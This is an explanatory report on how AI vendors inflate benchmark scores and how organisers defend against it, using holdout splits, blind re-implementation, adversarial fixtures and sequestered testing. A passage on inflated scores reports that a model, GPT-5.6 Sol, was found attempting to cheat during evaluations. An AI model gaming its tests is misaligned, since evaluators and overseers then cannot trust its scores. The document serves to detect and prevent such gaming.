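# Holdout Sets, Blind Re-implementations and Adversarial Fixtures as Defences Against Benchmark Gaming by AI Vendors

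## How AI vendors tune to a benchmark, and three defences

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks, a procedure for giving them to a system, and a rule for scoring the results. Vendors, the companies whose models, agents or other AI products are tested, publish the scores when they launch a product, and buyers use them to compare products. The scores also affect research funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long funding shortage, which lasted until a neural network won the ImageNet image-classification benchmark in 2012.

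A vendor therefore has reason to raise its score whether or not the product improves. Benchmark gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Benchmark organisers have three main defences, each of which protects a different part of a benchmark run. They can keep part of the test secret, ask people who have never seen the scoring code to write their own version of it, and build test cases that expose shortcuts.

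### The parts of a benchmark run

In a multiple-choice science test, for example, each question is an item. The system under test is whatever the vendor submits. It may be a model alone or a model inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let the model work as an agent, such as by searching the web or retrying after an error. A program called the harness sends the items to the system, collects the outputs and computes the scores.

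Suppose the model answers item 17 with three paragraphs that end "so the second option is right". The scoring adapter, which is the code that connects one system or benchmark to the harness and turns raw outputs into marks, has to convert this answer to B. It then compares B with the answer key, which holds the reference answers. For programming tasks, the key is usually a set of tests that correct code must pass. Where answers are free text and can't be scored by exact comparison, a second language model, called a judge, marks the output. The reported number is the average of the marks, or the average of these averages across several datasets.

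Any of these parts can shift the result while the model stays the same. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the language model Soofi S, describes a single harness setting that moved the score on Minerva-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, from 9.8 to 79.4.

### How a vendor can raise the number

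The bluntest method is to train on the test items. Contamination is the general term for test items, answers or close copies of them getting into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it should have had to work out. A paraphrased or translated item has the same answer, and a search for matching text will often miss it.

A vendor can fill its training data with practice material in the test's format and on its topics without using any actual test items. Whether this training on the type of task counts as gaming is less clear, since practice at algebra does improve algebra. It is still a problem because readers take a score on a few tested tasks as evidence about many untested ones. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer who wants a high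 score. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, no reward rule can guarantee that the developer's best move is to build the model society would prefer. Keeping every test item secret does not change that result.

Some methods do not change the training data. A vendor can try many variants of a model and report only the best score, which reflects luck as well as ability. It can also build a scaffold that detects a benchmark's items, file names or prompt wording and switches to stored answers, or to a slower and more expensive mode that ordinary customers never get.

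Vendors can also exploit the scoring rule. A system with a 40% chance of solving any given task on each independent attempt scores about 40% when only first attempts count. If the vendor counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the same system scores about 92% (one minus 0.6 to the fifth power). Both figures are accurate, but a chart that compares the second with a rival's first-attempt score is misleading. The vendor can also lower the rival's score by configuring the rival's system badly.

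An inflated score does not prove that a vendor gamed the benchmark deliberately. Public test items spread across the web, and crawlers collect them. OpenAI published the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated" and some of its tests as flawed, but does not present the leakage as deliberate. A model may also cheat during a test without prompting from its vendor. According to Frischholz's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempting this on an unprecedented scale. The organiser gets an inaccurate score in all of these cases, but only deliberate gaming is a reason to distrust the vendor's next submission.

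### Rephrased GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell intent from accident using scores alone. Soofi, a publicly funded German consortium, built Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters. Its technical report listed a score of 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, scored 33.8%. Outsiders then inspected the training data and found machine-written paraphrases of GPQA questions. The developers checked their pipeline and confirmed the finding.

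The paraphrases came from a dataset called QA-base. Many benchmarks have two parts, a training split and a test split, and QA-base contains reworded versions of the training splits of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. The developers included it on purpose and cite similar material in the training mixes of other open models. Even a flawless QA-base would therefore have trained the model on the type of task found in those benchmarks.

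GPQA, however, has no training split. All of its questions are in a single split, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The script that assembled QA-base selected splits by label, so it included the whole test. Droste and colleagues give this explanation but write that checking the label "was our responsibility".

The developers had watched benchmark scores throughout this stage of training and noticed nothing unusual. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the stage's data pool. GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 correct answers to 86, with no jump when the paraphrases entered. Over the same period, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points, and the score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose by 9.0, so an 11-point gain did not stand out. The curves don't show whether the model learned to solve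 the questions or had already seen them in other words, so a vendor's training curves are poor evidence that a score is uncontaminated.

An audit found the same labelling error for three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. This is fairly good evidence that the contamination was accidental, because the developers reported no scores on those three and had nothing to gain from contaminating them. They publicly withdrew the GPQA scores, recomputed every model's average without GPQA, and issued a corrected QA-base. They also withdrew a group of results under the heading "held-out", which had included GPQA. That heading had not protected GPQA from contamination, because its questions are public and any data pipeline can pick them up.

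The clean-up has gaps. The revised report still includes the 43.4 in its detailed tables and still attributes the gain mainly to reasoning-oriented training data. One of the two new safeguards addresses the cause by checking each dataset's splits against its original publication. The other screens training data for word sequences that overlap with test items, but it would probably have missed these items because a good paraphrase shares few long word sequences with its source.

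### How many datasets it takes to top a leaderboard

Contamination of GPQA inflated one result among many. Leaderboards often rank models on dozens of datasets at once, which might make them harder to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) measures how much harder, using the mathematics of elections. It treats each dataset as a voter who ranks the models as candidates. Training a model on one dataset then resembles bribing one voter to move a candidate up the ballot, a problem that election theorists call shift bribery.

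They used real scores for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, from the HELM leaderboard, and for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. For each model, they computed the smallest number of datasets it would have to be trained on to take first place, assuming that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else.

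Which datasets a vendor should cheat on depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines scores. Under a plain average, the vendor should pick the datasets where its model has the most room to improve. Suppose the model averages 60 over ten datasets and the leader averages 66, which leaves the model 60 points short in total. If it scores 40 on its weakest dataset, training on that dataset alone could raise the score to 100 and draw the model level. Under mean win rate, the leaderboard calculates the share of models that a system matches or beats on each dataset, then averages those shares. A jump from 40 to 100 then helps only by the number of rivals the model overtakes on that dataset. The study also tried the median score and a pairwise majority rule, under which the winner must match or beat every rival on at least half the datasets.

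| How the leaderboard combines datasets | MMLU: datasets needed by the median model (of 57) | MMLU: models that need five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard: datasets needed by the median model (of 24) | BIG-Bench Hard: models that need five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 (28%) | 14% | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9% | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 5% | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
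| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 5% | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

Gordienko and colleagues conclude that mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate, which is clearly true for the median model, but that model is a long way from first place. The vendors with most to gain are already near the top, and for them the columns on five or fewer datasets matter more. In those columns, mean win rate has no advantage over pairwise majority on MMLU and does slightly worse on BIG-Bench Hard, though the margins of error overlap. Under mean win rate, a model's score also changes when other models join or leave the table, which is partly why HELM's maintainers used a plain average for a newer leaderboard in 2025.

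The study also proves that finding the smallest set of datasets a cheat needs is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every case efficiently. That offers little protection, because standard solvers found exact answers for both leaderboards. The study overstates a cheat's power by assuming perfect scores after training, when real leaks often help only in part. But counting datasets may overstate the difficulty of cheating, since all 57 MMLU subjects come from one public benchmark and a vendor willing to train on sixteen of them could about as easily train on them all. A better rule for combining scores forces a cheat to train on more of the test, which may make the cheating easier to catch, but vendors can still train on every public item.

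### Three defences

A holdout is the part of a test that the organiser keeps secret from vendors, while publishing the rest as the public split. If a system scores 80 on the public split and 68 on the holdout, the public-holdout gap of 12 points suggests that the system had already been exposed to the public items, provided the two parts are equally hard. Secrecy can also broaden what vendors train for. In the model of Truong and colleagues, a developer has reason to prepare for every task that might come up when an evaluator draws tasks at random from a private pool. This benefit shrinks as the developer sees more tasks. Their upper bound on the harm grows with m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks seen so far and N is the total number of tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten shown per round, the bound reaches 9% of its ceiling after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. Showing fewer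 tasks per round slows this exposure but makes each score noisier.

The second defence is blind re-implementation, in which programmers who have seen neither the original scoring code nor its results write a new version from the specification alone. The organiser then runs the original and rewritten benchmarks under matched conditions, in what is called a parity experiment, and looks for differences in scores. A difference may come from a bug in either version or from a choice missing from the specification. The experiment should reveal, for example, a setting that changes scores on Minerva-500 by 70 points.

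A fixture is a prepared input, environment or submission with a known correct outcome. An adversarial fixture is designed so that a shortcut leads to the wrong outcome. Some adversarial fixtures test the scorer. For example, a scorer is broken if it gives an empty answer anything above zero. Others test the system, for instance by changing one quantity in a well-known question so that the memorised answer is wrong.

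| Gaming route | Holdout | Blind re-implementation | Adversarial fixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on items or paraphrases | Yes, while the items stay secret | No | Partly: altered items catch recalled answers |
| Training on the type of task | No, if the secret items are of the same type | No | No, unless the skill rests on a shortcut |
| Reporting the best of many variants | Partly: only if the vendor sees few holdout scores | No | No |
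| Special-casing the test | Partly: defeats stored answers, but not code that recognises the harness | No | Partly: disguised items can avoid the trigger |
| Departing from the published scoring rule | No | Yes | Partly: wrong answers must score zero |
| Choosing the kindest rule the specification allows | No | No | No |
| Configuring a rival badly | No | Partly: finds a faulty scoring adapter, but not a poor prompt | Partly: correct answers in the rival's format must score full marks |
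| The model cheating during the test (not a vendor's tactic) | No | No | Partly: catches the tricks that the fixtures' designers foresaw |

None of the three defences properly addresses two of the rows. The organiser can stop vendors from choosing the most favourable scoring rule by fixing the number of attempts, the judge and the averaging method before anyone submits, though a vendor can still publish its own figures elsewhere under its own rule. Training on the type of task is harder to prevent, because narrow practice on a familiar type improves scores on secret items as well as public ones. Truong and colleagues propose continually adding kinds of task that the benchmark has missed, using evidence from outside it. In their model, refreshing the items without changing the mix of tasks does not stop a developer from learning that mix and specialising in it.

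## Splitting the test: how many items to hold back and how to choose them

Most of the work of splitting a test is making the public split and the holdout equally hard for a system that has seen neither. Nearly all of that work has to happen before the first vendor submits.

### From one pool of items to two matched parts

The organiser should write and check every item before deciding which to publish. People who know that an item will stay secret may write it differently, and a holdout added months later usually comes from different writers or methods. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes a benchmark that reuses public puzzles from the ARC series, in which a solver has to infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, and adds new puzzles for the private part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 3.7 to 5.6 points higher on the new puzzles than on the reused ones. If that difference had remained,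 a system could have gained five points from memorised public puzzles and still shown no gap between its public and private scores.

The next step is to check for near-duplicates, secret items that ask the same thing as a public one in different words. A system trained on the public item has in effect seen both. Text matching misses good paraphrases, so *Continual-ARC* compared what the puzzles require. It ran each candidate puzzle's solver, a program that applies the puzzle's rule, on all 1,920 public tasks from the first two ARC versions. It dropped six of the 98 candidates because their solvers also worked on public tasks. Ordinary questions have no solver, but a language model can list the public items most similar to each one for a person to judge. The search should extend to other benchmarks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which describes a programming benchmark with 76 of its 100 tasks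 kept secret, checked for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets.

The organiser should put all items from one source on the same side of the split. Two bug fixes in the same codebase are separate tasks, but training on one teaches a model about the code behind the other. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests whether agents can build whole web products through a long series of feature requests. It has 241 requests but only 17 products, of which Catasta published eight and held back nine.

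The organiser then stratifies, which means sorting the items by topic and difficulty and drawing from each group separately. If 60 of 300 items concern law and the holdout will have 50 items, a simple random draw puts ten law items in the holdout on average, but anything from five to fifteen would be unremarkable. The score of a model that is good at law would rise or fall with that number. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) stratified a benchmark of 1,670 items from Thai court decisions, drawing 29 or 30 secret items from each of 17 fields of law. Within each field, it also preserved the proportion of cases whose law Thailand has since amended or repealed.

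Item writers often misjudge difficulty, so it is better to base these groups on measured results. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the organisers tested the puzzles on people and removed from all three evaluation sets any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. Very narrow groups contain too few items each. In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) plans a 600-item translation test for two written forms of Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola, and holds back 30% of the items instead of the usual 20%. This gives the held-back set about nine items, rather than six, for most of the eleven language features under test. Nine items are enough to keep the mix balanced but far too few to compare two systems on one feature.

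Within each group, a program should assign the items at random, because people who choose by hand tend to publish the clearest items and hold back the odd ones. Rerunning the program until the split looks good is also choosing by hand. To prevent this, the organiser should fix the numbered list of items first, then take the random seed from an outside event, such as a lottery draw on a date announced in advance.

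Finally, the organiser runs several reference systems that have not trained on either part and compares their scores. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models three times on every item, with each answer scored from 0 to 10. Each model's scores on the 500 secret items and on 498 items meant for release differed by 0.05 points on average and by 0.16 at most. The models' rankings on the two parts were also almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 across three test settings, where 1 means the rankings are the same.

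The match is close, and the small differences may be due to chance. When the models answered from memory, ten of the 13 scored slightly higher on the items for release. When they received the relevant law with the question, the four general-purpose models scored 0.03 to 0.11 points lower on those items, while eight of the other nine scored higher, so the balance may vary between systems. None of the 13 reached 6 points in any setting, whereas the best commercial models reach about 8, so it would be worth checking the match with stronger systems.

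If the parts don't match, the organiser can redraw the split or exchange items, as long as no vendor has submitted yet. *Continual-ARC* removed the difference between its parts by keeping 50 of the 92 remaining candidates. Selecting items by their scores can produce a false match, since some items look hard only because the reference model was unlucky, and they will look easier next time. A fresh set of runs, preferably with another model, shows whether the parts really match.

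### Hashes and canary strings

Before the first submission, the organiser should publish a cryptographic hash of the holdout, which is a short code computed from the file by a function such as SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different one, and there is no publicly known practical way to recover the file from the code or to build another file that matches it. If a vendor later alleges that the organiser swapped items after seeing the results, an auditor can recompute the hash from the stored file and compare it with the published one. The file should include the answer key, because changing an answer also alters scores.

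Hashing each item separately lets the organiser reveal one item later without revealing the rest. But short entries can be guessed from their hashes. The answer to a four-option question has only four possible values, so anyone can hash all four and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing, and keeping that string secret, prevents this. A matching hash proves only that the entry hasn't changed since the organiser published the hash. It doesn't prove that the items stayed private or that the draw was fair.

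A canary string is a long random marker that appears nowhere else on the web, and it belongs in the public files. Developers who want to avoid contamination can drop every training document that contains it. An outsider can also give a model the start of the string and see whether the model completes the rest, which would suggest that it trained on a benchmark file. Akarajaradwong and colleagues put a canary string in every file they released.

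Canary strings often fail. Filtering is voluntary, and a vendor that wants to game the benchmark won't do it. The string also marks a file rather than each question, so someone who posts a question on a forum, converts the dataset to another format or paraphrases a question usually leaves the string behind. For this reason, a canary filter would probably have missed the reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data. The string is unreliable evidence that a model trained on the test. A model may have learned it from web pages that quote it without the questions, and a vendor can delete it from the training data and keep the questions.

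*QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger barriers for its benchmark on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. Users must accept conditions before they get access, and the harness stores the answers in encrypted files that it decrypts only in memory. This keeps the answers away from web crawlers, but a user with access can still copy them, so the team also holds back a representative subset that every leaderboard entrant has to take. Küpers plans to publish the 180 "blind" items with their translations and ask developers not to look at them while building a system, but expects the translations to end up in training data eventually. This may reduce careless tuning, but it does not protect against deliberate gaming.

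### How many items a holdout needs

Even with perfectly matched parts, a clean system will rarely score exactly the same on both. If its true success rate is p, and the parts have n₁ and n₂ items, the standard error of the gap is

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Chance alone keeps the gap within about two standard errors of zero 95% of the time.

If a system solves half the items on a benchmark with 250 public and 50 held-out items, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and the standard error of the gap between its public and held-out scores is √(0.25 × (1/250 + 1/50)) = 0.077, or 7.7 points. Only gaps above about 15 points, twice the standard error, stand out from chance. Adding public items barely helps, because most of the sum comes from the 1/50 term. With 1,000 public items and the same 50 held out, the standard error is still 7.2 points. Splitting the original 300 items equally would reduce it to 5.8.

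Suppose systems score around 70% and the organiser wants an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a true 5-point gap between the two parts of the test. The gap then has to equal about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 as a margin. With n items in each part, this gives n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (2.8/0.05)², or about 1,300. With a smaller holdout, where 5 points equals only two standard errors, a true 5-point gap would fall below the threshold about half the time.

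| True gap to detect | Items in each part, average score 50% | Average score 70% | Average score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,568 | 1,317 | 564 |
| 10 points | 392 | 329 | 141 |
| 15 points | 174 | 146 | 63 |

Few benchmarks have 2,600 good items, so most holdouts can detect only heavy memorisation. The formula treats every item as an independent pass or fail. Partial credit and careful stratification usually make the true error smaller, while items that share a source make it larger. Running each item several times averages out the system's randomness, but not the chance variation from which items were held back.

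Large holdouts also cost more to run. Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $1.74 per item on NitiBench+ when it could search a law database. At that rate, one pass over the 500 secret items costs about $870, and three passes over all 1,670 items would cost about $8,700.

### Designs with three or more parts

In a two-part design, the organiser has to use the same holdout to rank vendors and to detect contamination of the public split. Every run exposes the holdout a little, and if it leaks, the organiser has no replacement. Dividing the test into more parts lets the organiser use a different holdout for each job.

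NitiBench+ has a test split of 500 items, a validation split of 498 and a reserve of 672. The organisers rank models on the test split and publish neither its text nor its case identifiers. The validation split is public. Developers can practise on it, and a model's test score is compared with its validation score. The reserve is meant to replace the test split after a leak, but it can't do so fully because securities and finance has only 56 items in total. The test split uses 29 or 30 of them, which leaves too few for a second test split of the same size and topic mix, even before any go to the validation split. An organiser who wants a reserve should plan its size topic by topic.

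The ARC-AGI benchmarks have two secret sets of tasks, separated by who handles them. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the November 2026 counts for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private tasks. The training tasks teach the format, and developers use the public evaluation tasks to measure their own progress. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks. It has to send these tasks to other companies' servers, so it accepts that some may leak over time. The private tasks decide a prize competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to them, so the competition still has a clean set if the semi-private tasks leak. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report record scores only on the two secret sets.

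ARC Prize accepts an outside submission to ARC-AGI-2 when its public and semi-private scores agree to within 3 points. That is very strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a system solves three quarters of them, the gap between its two scores has a standard error of 5.6 points, so a clean system would exceed the limit by chance about 59% of the time. The true rate is lower if the organisers' matching of the two sets removes some of the random variation. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land suggests several causes for the difference, including weaker performance on unseen tasks and faults in OpenAI's service during the run. These may all be real, but the difference is only 0.6 standard errors, so chance alone could explain it.

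The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games and keeps most of them secret, with 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the public games as deliberately easier than the secret ones and different in kind, so that practice on them helps less. But ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and allows a difference of 15 points. On either account, the public games serve as a demonstration and don't match the secret games closely enough for a gap in scores to measure contamination.

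Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from real changes to software projects and divided the tasks by who owns the code as well as by whether the tasks are secret. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public and come from 11 open-source repositories. Another 858 held-out tasks come from 12 other open-source repositories and mirror the public set. Scale uses them to check whether models have overfitted to the public tasks, and Scale Labs states that it will not publish the results on its public leaderboards. This protects the tasks well, since vendors learn nothing from the scores, but outsiders can't use the check. The remaining 276 commercial tasks come from 18 private codebases that Scale obtained from start-ups. Scale keeps these tasks secret but publishes the scores, which test whether a model's ability carries over to business code that was never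 on the public web.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. Scale released a second version with 642 validated public tasks in September, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. When an organiser corrects the public set, it has to correct the secret parts too. Suppose that 30% of the tasks on both sides are impossible to pass, and an uncontaminated system solves 60% of the rest. It scores 42% on each side. If the organiser removes the broken tasks from the public side only, the system scores 60% there and 42% on the holdout, an 18-point gap without any contamination.

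The table applies the standard-error formula to these designs for a system that scores 50%, treating each item as an independent pass or fail.

| Benchmark | Public items | Secret items | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, first version, held-out set | 731 | 858 | 2.5 points |
| NitiBench+ | 498 | 500 | 3.2 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, first version, commercial set | 731 | 276 | 3.5 points |
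| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 120 | 120 | 6.5 points |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 24 | 76 | 11.7 points |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | 25 | 55 | 12.1 points |
| ViBench 2.0, counting products | 8 | 9 | 24.3 points |

### Dividing at random, by source or by date

A random split gives the fairest comparison because only chance can make the two parts differ. When many items share a source, however, a random split puts some of them on each side, and the public items then reveal part of the holdout. Splitting by source prevents this, but a score gap could then come from prior exposure or from a difference in difficulty. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, which come from start-ups' code. The standard error of that gap is 2.9 points, so chance could explain it. Even a much larger gap would not show whether the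 model had seen the public repositories before or the start-ups' code was harder.

The two parts also need identical test settings. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 15.7% on the commercial set and 41.8% on the public set, but Scale's announcement gives its public score as 23.3%. The gap is therefore either 26 points or 8, depending on which public score is used.

Splitting by source also makes the effective number of items smaller than the actual number, because a model that copes well with one repository tends to solve many of its tasks. If items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The public part of SWE-bench Pro averaged about 66 tasks per repository. With a correlation of only 0.05, its 731 tasks provide as much information as about 171 independent ones, and the 858 held-out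 tasks as much as about 190. The standard error of the gap rises from 2.5 points to 5.3. More repositories with fewer tasks each would help more than extra tasks from the same repositories.

A good compromise is to randomise whole sources. The organiser pairs repositories that are similar in language, size and reference-system scores, then tosses a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. This keeps related tasks on the same side of the split, and the assignment is otherwise random.

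A split by date puts older items in the public part and newer ones in the holdout, because a model can't have trained on an item that didn't exist when its training ended. Later models can train on the newer items unless those stay secret, and the protection depends on vendors reporting their training dates correctly. Splitting by date also changes what the test measures. In the narcotics section of NitiBench+, 69 of 74 cases depend on law that Thailand has since repealed, and the models score poorly there partly because they learned the current code. A split by the date of the court decision would tend to put such cases in the public part, so the holdout might look easier for reasons unrelated to contamination. For a benchmark that has to compare public and secret scores, a random draw of whole sources is usually better. Dates are more useful for choosing fresh items once a holdout has leaked.

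### What developers lose when items stay secret

Honest developers can't learn from the items in the holdout. To measure how useful such items can be, Prakash and colleagues trained two open models on several hundred worked answers to 45 QUARCH questions on memory systems and matrix multiplication, together with explanations from GPT-5.2. They then asked the models to design a chip's memory within strict limits on area and energy. Gemma 3 27B succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, up from 6 before the training, and Llama 3.3 70B in 19, up from 11.

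The gain is too large to be explained by chance, but it came partly from a stronger model's explanations, and the experiment doesn't show how much the questions alone contributed. The gain required only 45 of the benchmark's 2,671 questions, which suggests an organiser can publish a small training set with full explanations and still keep most of the test secret.

Secrecy can also stop outsiders from repeating a result. NitiBench+ holds back its law database and search tool along with the test split, so users of the public split can't reproduce the setting used to rank the models. This matters most in fields with little other material. Küpers found no published translation benchmark for Oshiwambo, and in such a case publishing everything may help developers more than a strict holdout, provided that nobody treats the "blind" score as safe from gaming.

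## Running a vendor's model on secret items without showing them to the vendor

A holdout is useful only if the organiser can test systems on it without giving the items away. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, because the organiser can run it on its own computers and the items never leave them. But most leading commercial models are closed, meaning the vendor keeps the weights on its own servers and outsiders send prompts and receive answers over the internet through an interface called an API. To test a closed model, the organiser therefore has to send its secret items to the vendor.

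### What a vendor learns from a test through its API

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vendor receives the questions as readable text. The organiser can withhold the answer key, but this only slows down a vendor that wants to cheat, because the vendor can pay experts to answer the questions or give the questions to a stronger model. The organiser can also leak the key by accident. If a closed model judges the answers, every call to it sends its vendor the question, the reference answer and often a rival's output. Running an open-weight judge on the organiser's own machines avoids this.

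The first test of a model through an API can still be fair, even though it exposes the questions to the vendor. The model's training ended before the questions arrived, so the exposure can't help that model unless the vendor's servers recognise the test and treat it specially. It can help the vendor's next model, which may train on stored prompts months later. An organiser with a fresh holdout can therefore get one round of fair scores without hiding the items, ideally by testing every closed model within a few days. For a second round, the organiser needs new items unless it hid the old ones from the vendors during the first.

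Using an ordinary paid account makes deliberate harvesting harder because it mixes the test traffic with everyone else's. But several hundred expert-level questions, each sent three times in an afternoon, are not hard to spot. Adding a canary string to the prompts helps an honest vendor filter them out of its training data, but it also helps a dishonest vendor find and keep them.

### Whom the organiser and the vendor have to trust

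The vendor also has secrets, mainly its weights and the code that runs them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both sides. The table lists four arrangements, from the weakest protection for the items to the strongest.

| Arrangement | Who can read the secret questions | Whom the organiser has to trust | Whom the vendor has to trust |
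|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | The vendor | The vendor | Nobody new |
| API use under a no-logging contract | The vendor's systems, while they process the questions | The vendor to keep its promise and to configure its systems correctly | Nobody new |
| Vendor hands its software to a neutral tester | The tester | The tester | The tester |
| Secure enclave, hardware that shields a running program from the machine's operator | Only the organiser, if the design works | The chip makers, the cloud company and the approved code | The same |

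Under a no-logging contract, the vendor promises not to store the prompts or train on them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of an enclave test, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such contracts and zero-logging protocols "have long kept external test prompts confidential". All three also helped write *Double Blind Evals*, which warns that these safeguards could fail through an accidental leak. The paper gives no example of a no-logging agreement failing in this way. But an organiser cannot search a vendor's systems for stray copies, so the lack of known leaks is weak evidence that none has happened.

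A good contract names the places where copies of the items tend to collect, such as error logs, backups, abuse-monitoring queues and the systems of any outside company that hosts the model. It covers outputs as well as prompts, since an answer often restates the question. It also requires the vendor to report a breach, so the organiser knows when to replace the items.

### NIST's face recognition tests

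The third arrangement has long been used in face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects algorithms from developers and runs them on photographs that the developers never see. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) describes the tests as free, open to developers worldwide and "black box", meaning that NIST does not look inside the algorithms. For a 2019 study of how accuracy varies between demographic groups, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images.

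NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) sets out the terms. The developer encrypts its compiled software and sends it to NIST without the source code. NIST promises to protect the software as a business secret, not to share it without permission, and to use it only for the agreed test and for reruns if errors are found.

In return, NIST publishes every result under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software, so it can't hide a bad score by withdrawing after seeing it. Middling results become public too. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's best placing was 112th among more than 350 algorithms in NIST's test of whether two photographs show the same person.

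NIST also limits each developer to one submission every four calendar months in its main tracks. A developer who uses every slot gets about 15 scores in five years, whereas an API customer can run a test 15 times in a day. NIST used to hold these tests every two to four years, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*, but moved to continuous testing to fit developers' schedules better.

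NIST's approach has two weaknesses as a guide for other AI benchmarks. First, its agreement allows software that is not in use or on sale, so a developer may enter an algorithm that no customer can buy. Second, face recognition developers can send their product as a file that runs on NIST's hardware, but the weights of a leading language model represent an enormous investment and may need many specialised chips to run. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret.

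### AITE, NIST's programme for other kinds of AI

NIST is now extending sequestered testing beyond faces. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (24 July 2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST does the testing and plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of each score.

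The programme has four phases. In the first, NIST will accept a "very limited number" of additional tests and models while it works out its procedures with outside partners. It will take a small number in the second phase, mainly to widen the range of tasks, and a large number in the third. In the fourth, it will keep expanding the programme, aiming eventually for hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. NIST has set no dates for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

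AITE started with three tests. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The road map mentions results from a single model at launch, which the overview lists only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025, without giving scores.

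Because the example model is open, the launch did not test the hard part, persuading the vendor of a closed model to hand it over. In the programme's FAQ, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. Vendors may not consider that enough protection for their most valuable asset. Connecting NIST's test to the vendors' own servers instead would let them keep their models, but it would also send them the secret data.

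### How an enclave can hold both sides' secrets

A secure enclave encrypts everything a program keeps in memory. The chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so the company that runs the machine can switch the enclave off but can't read its contents.

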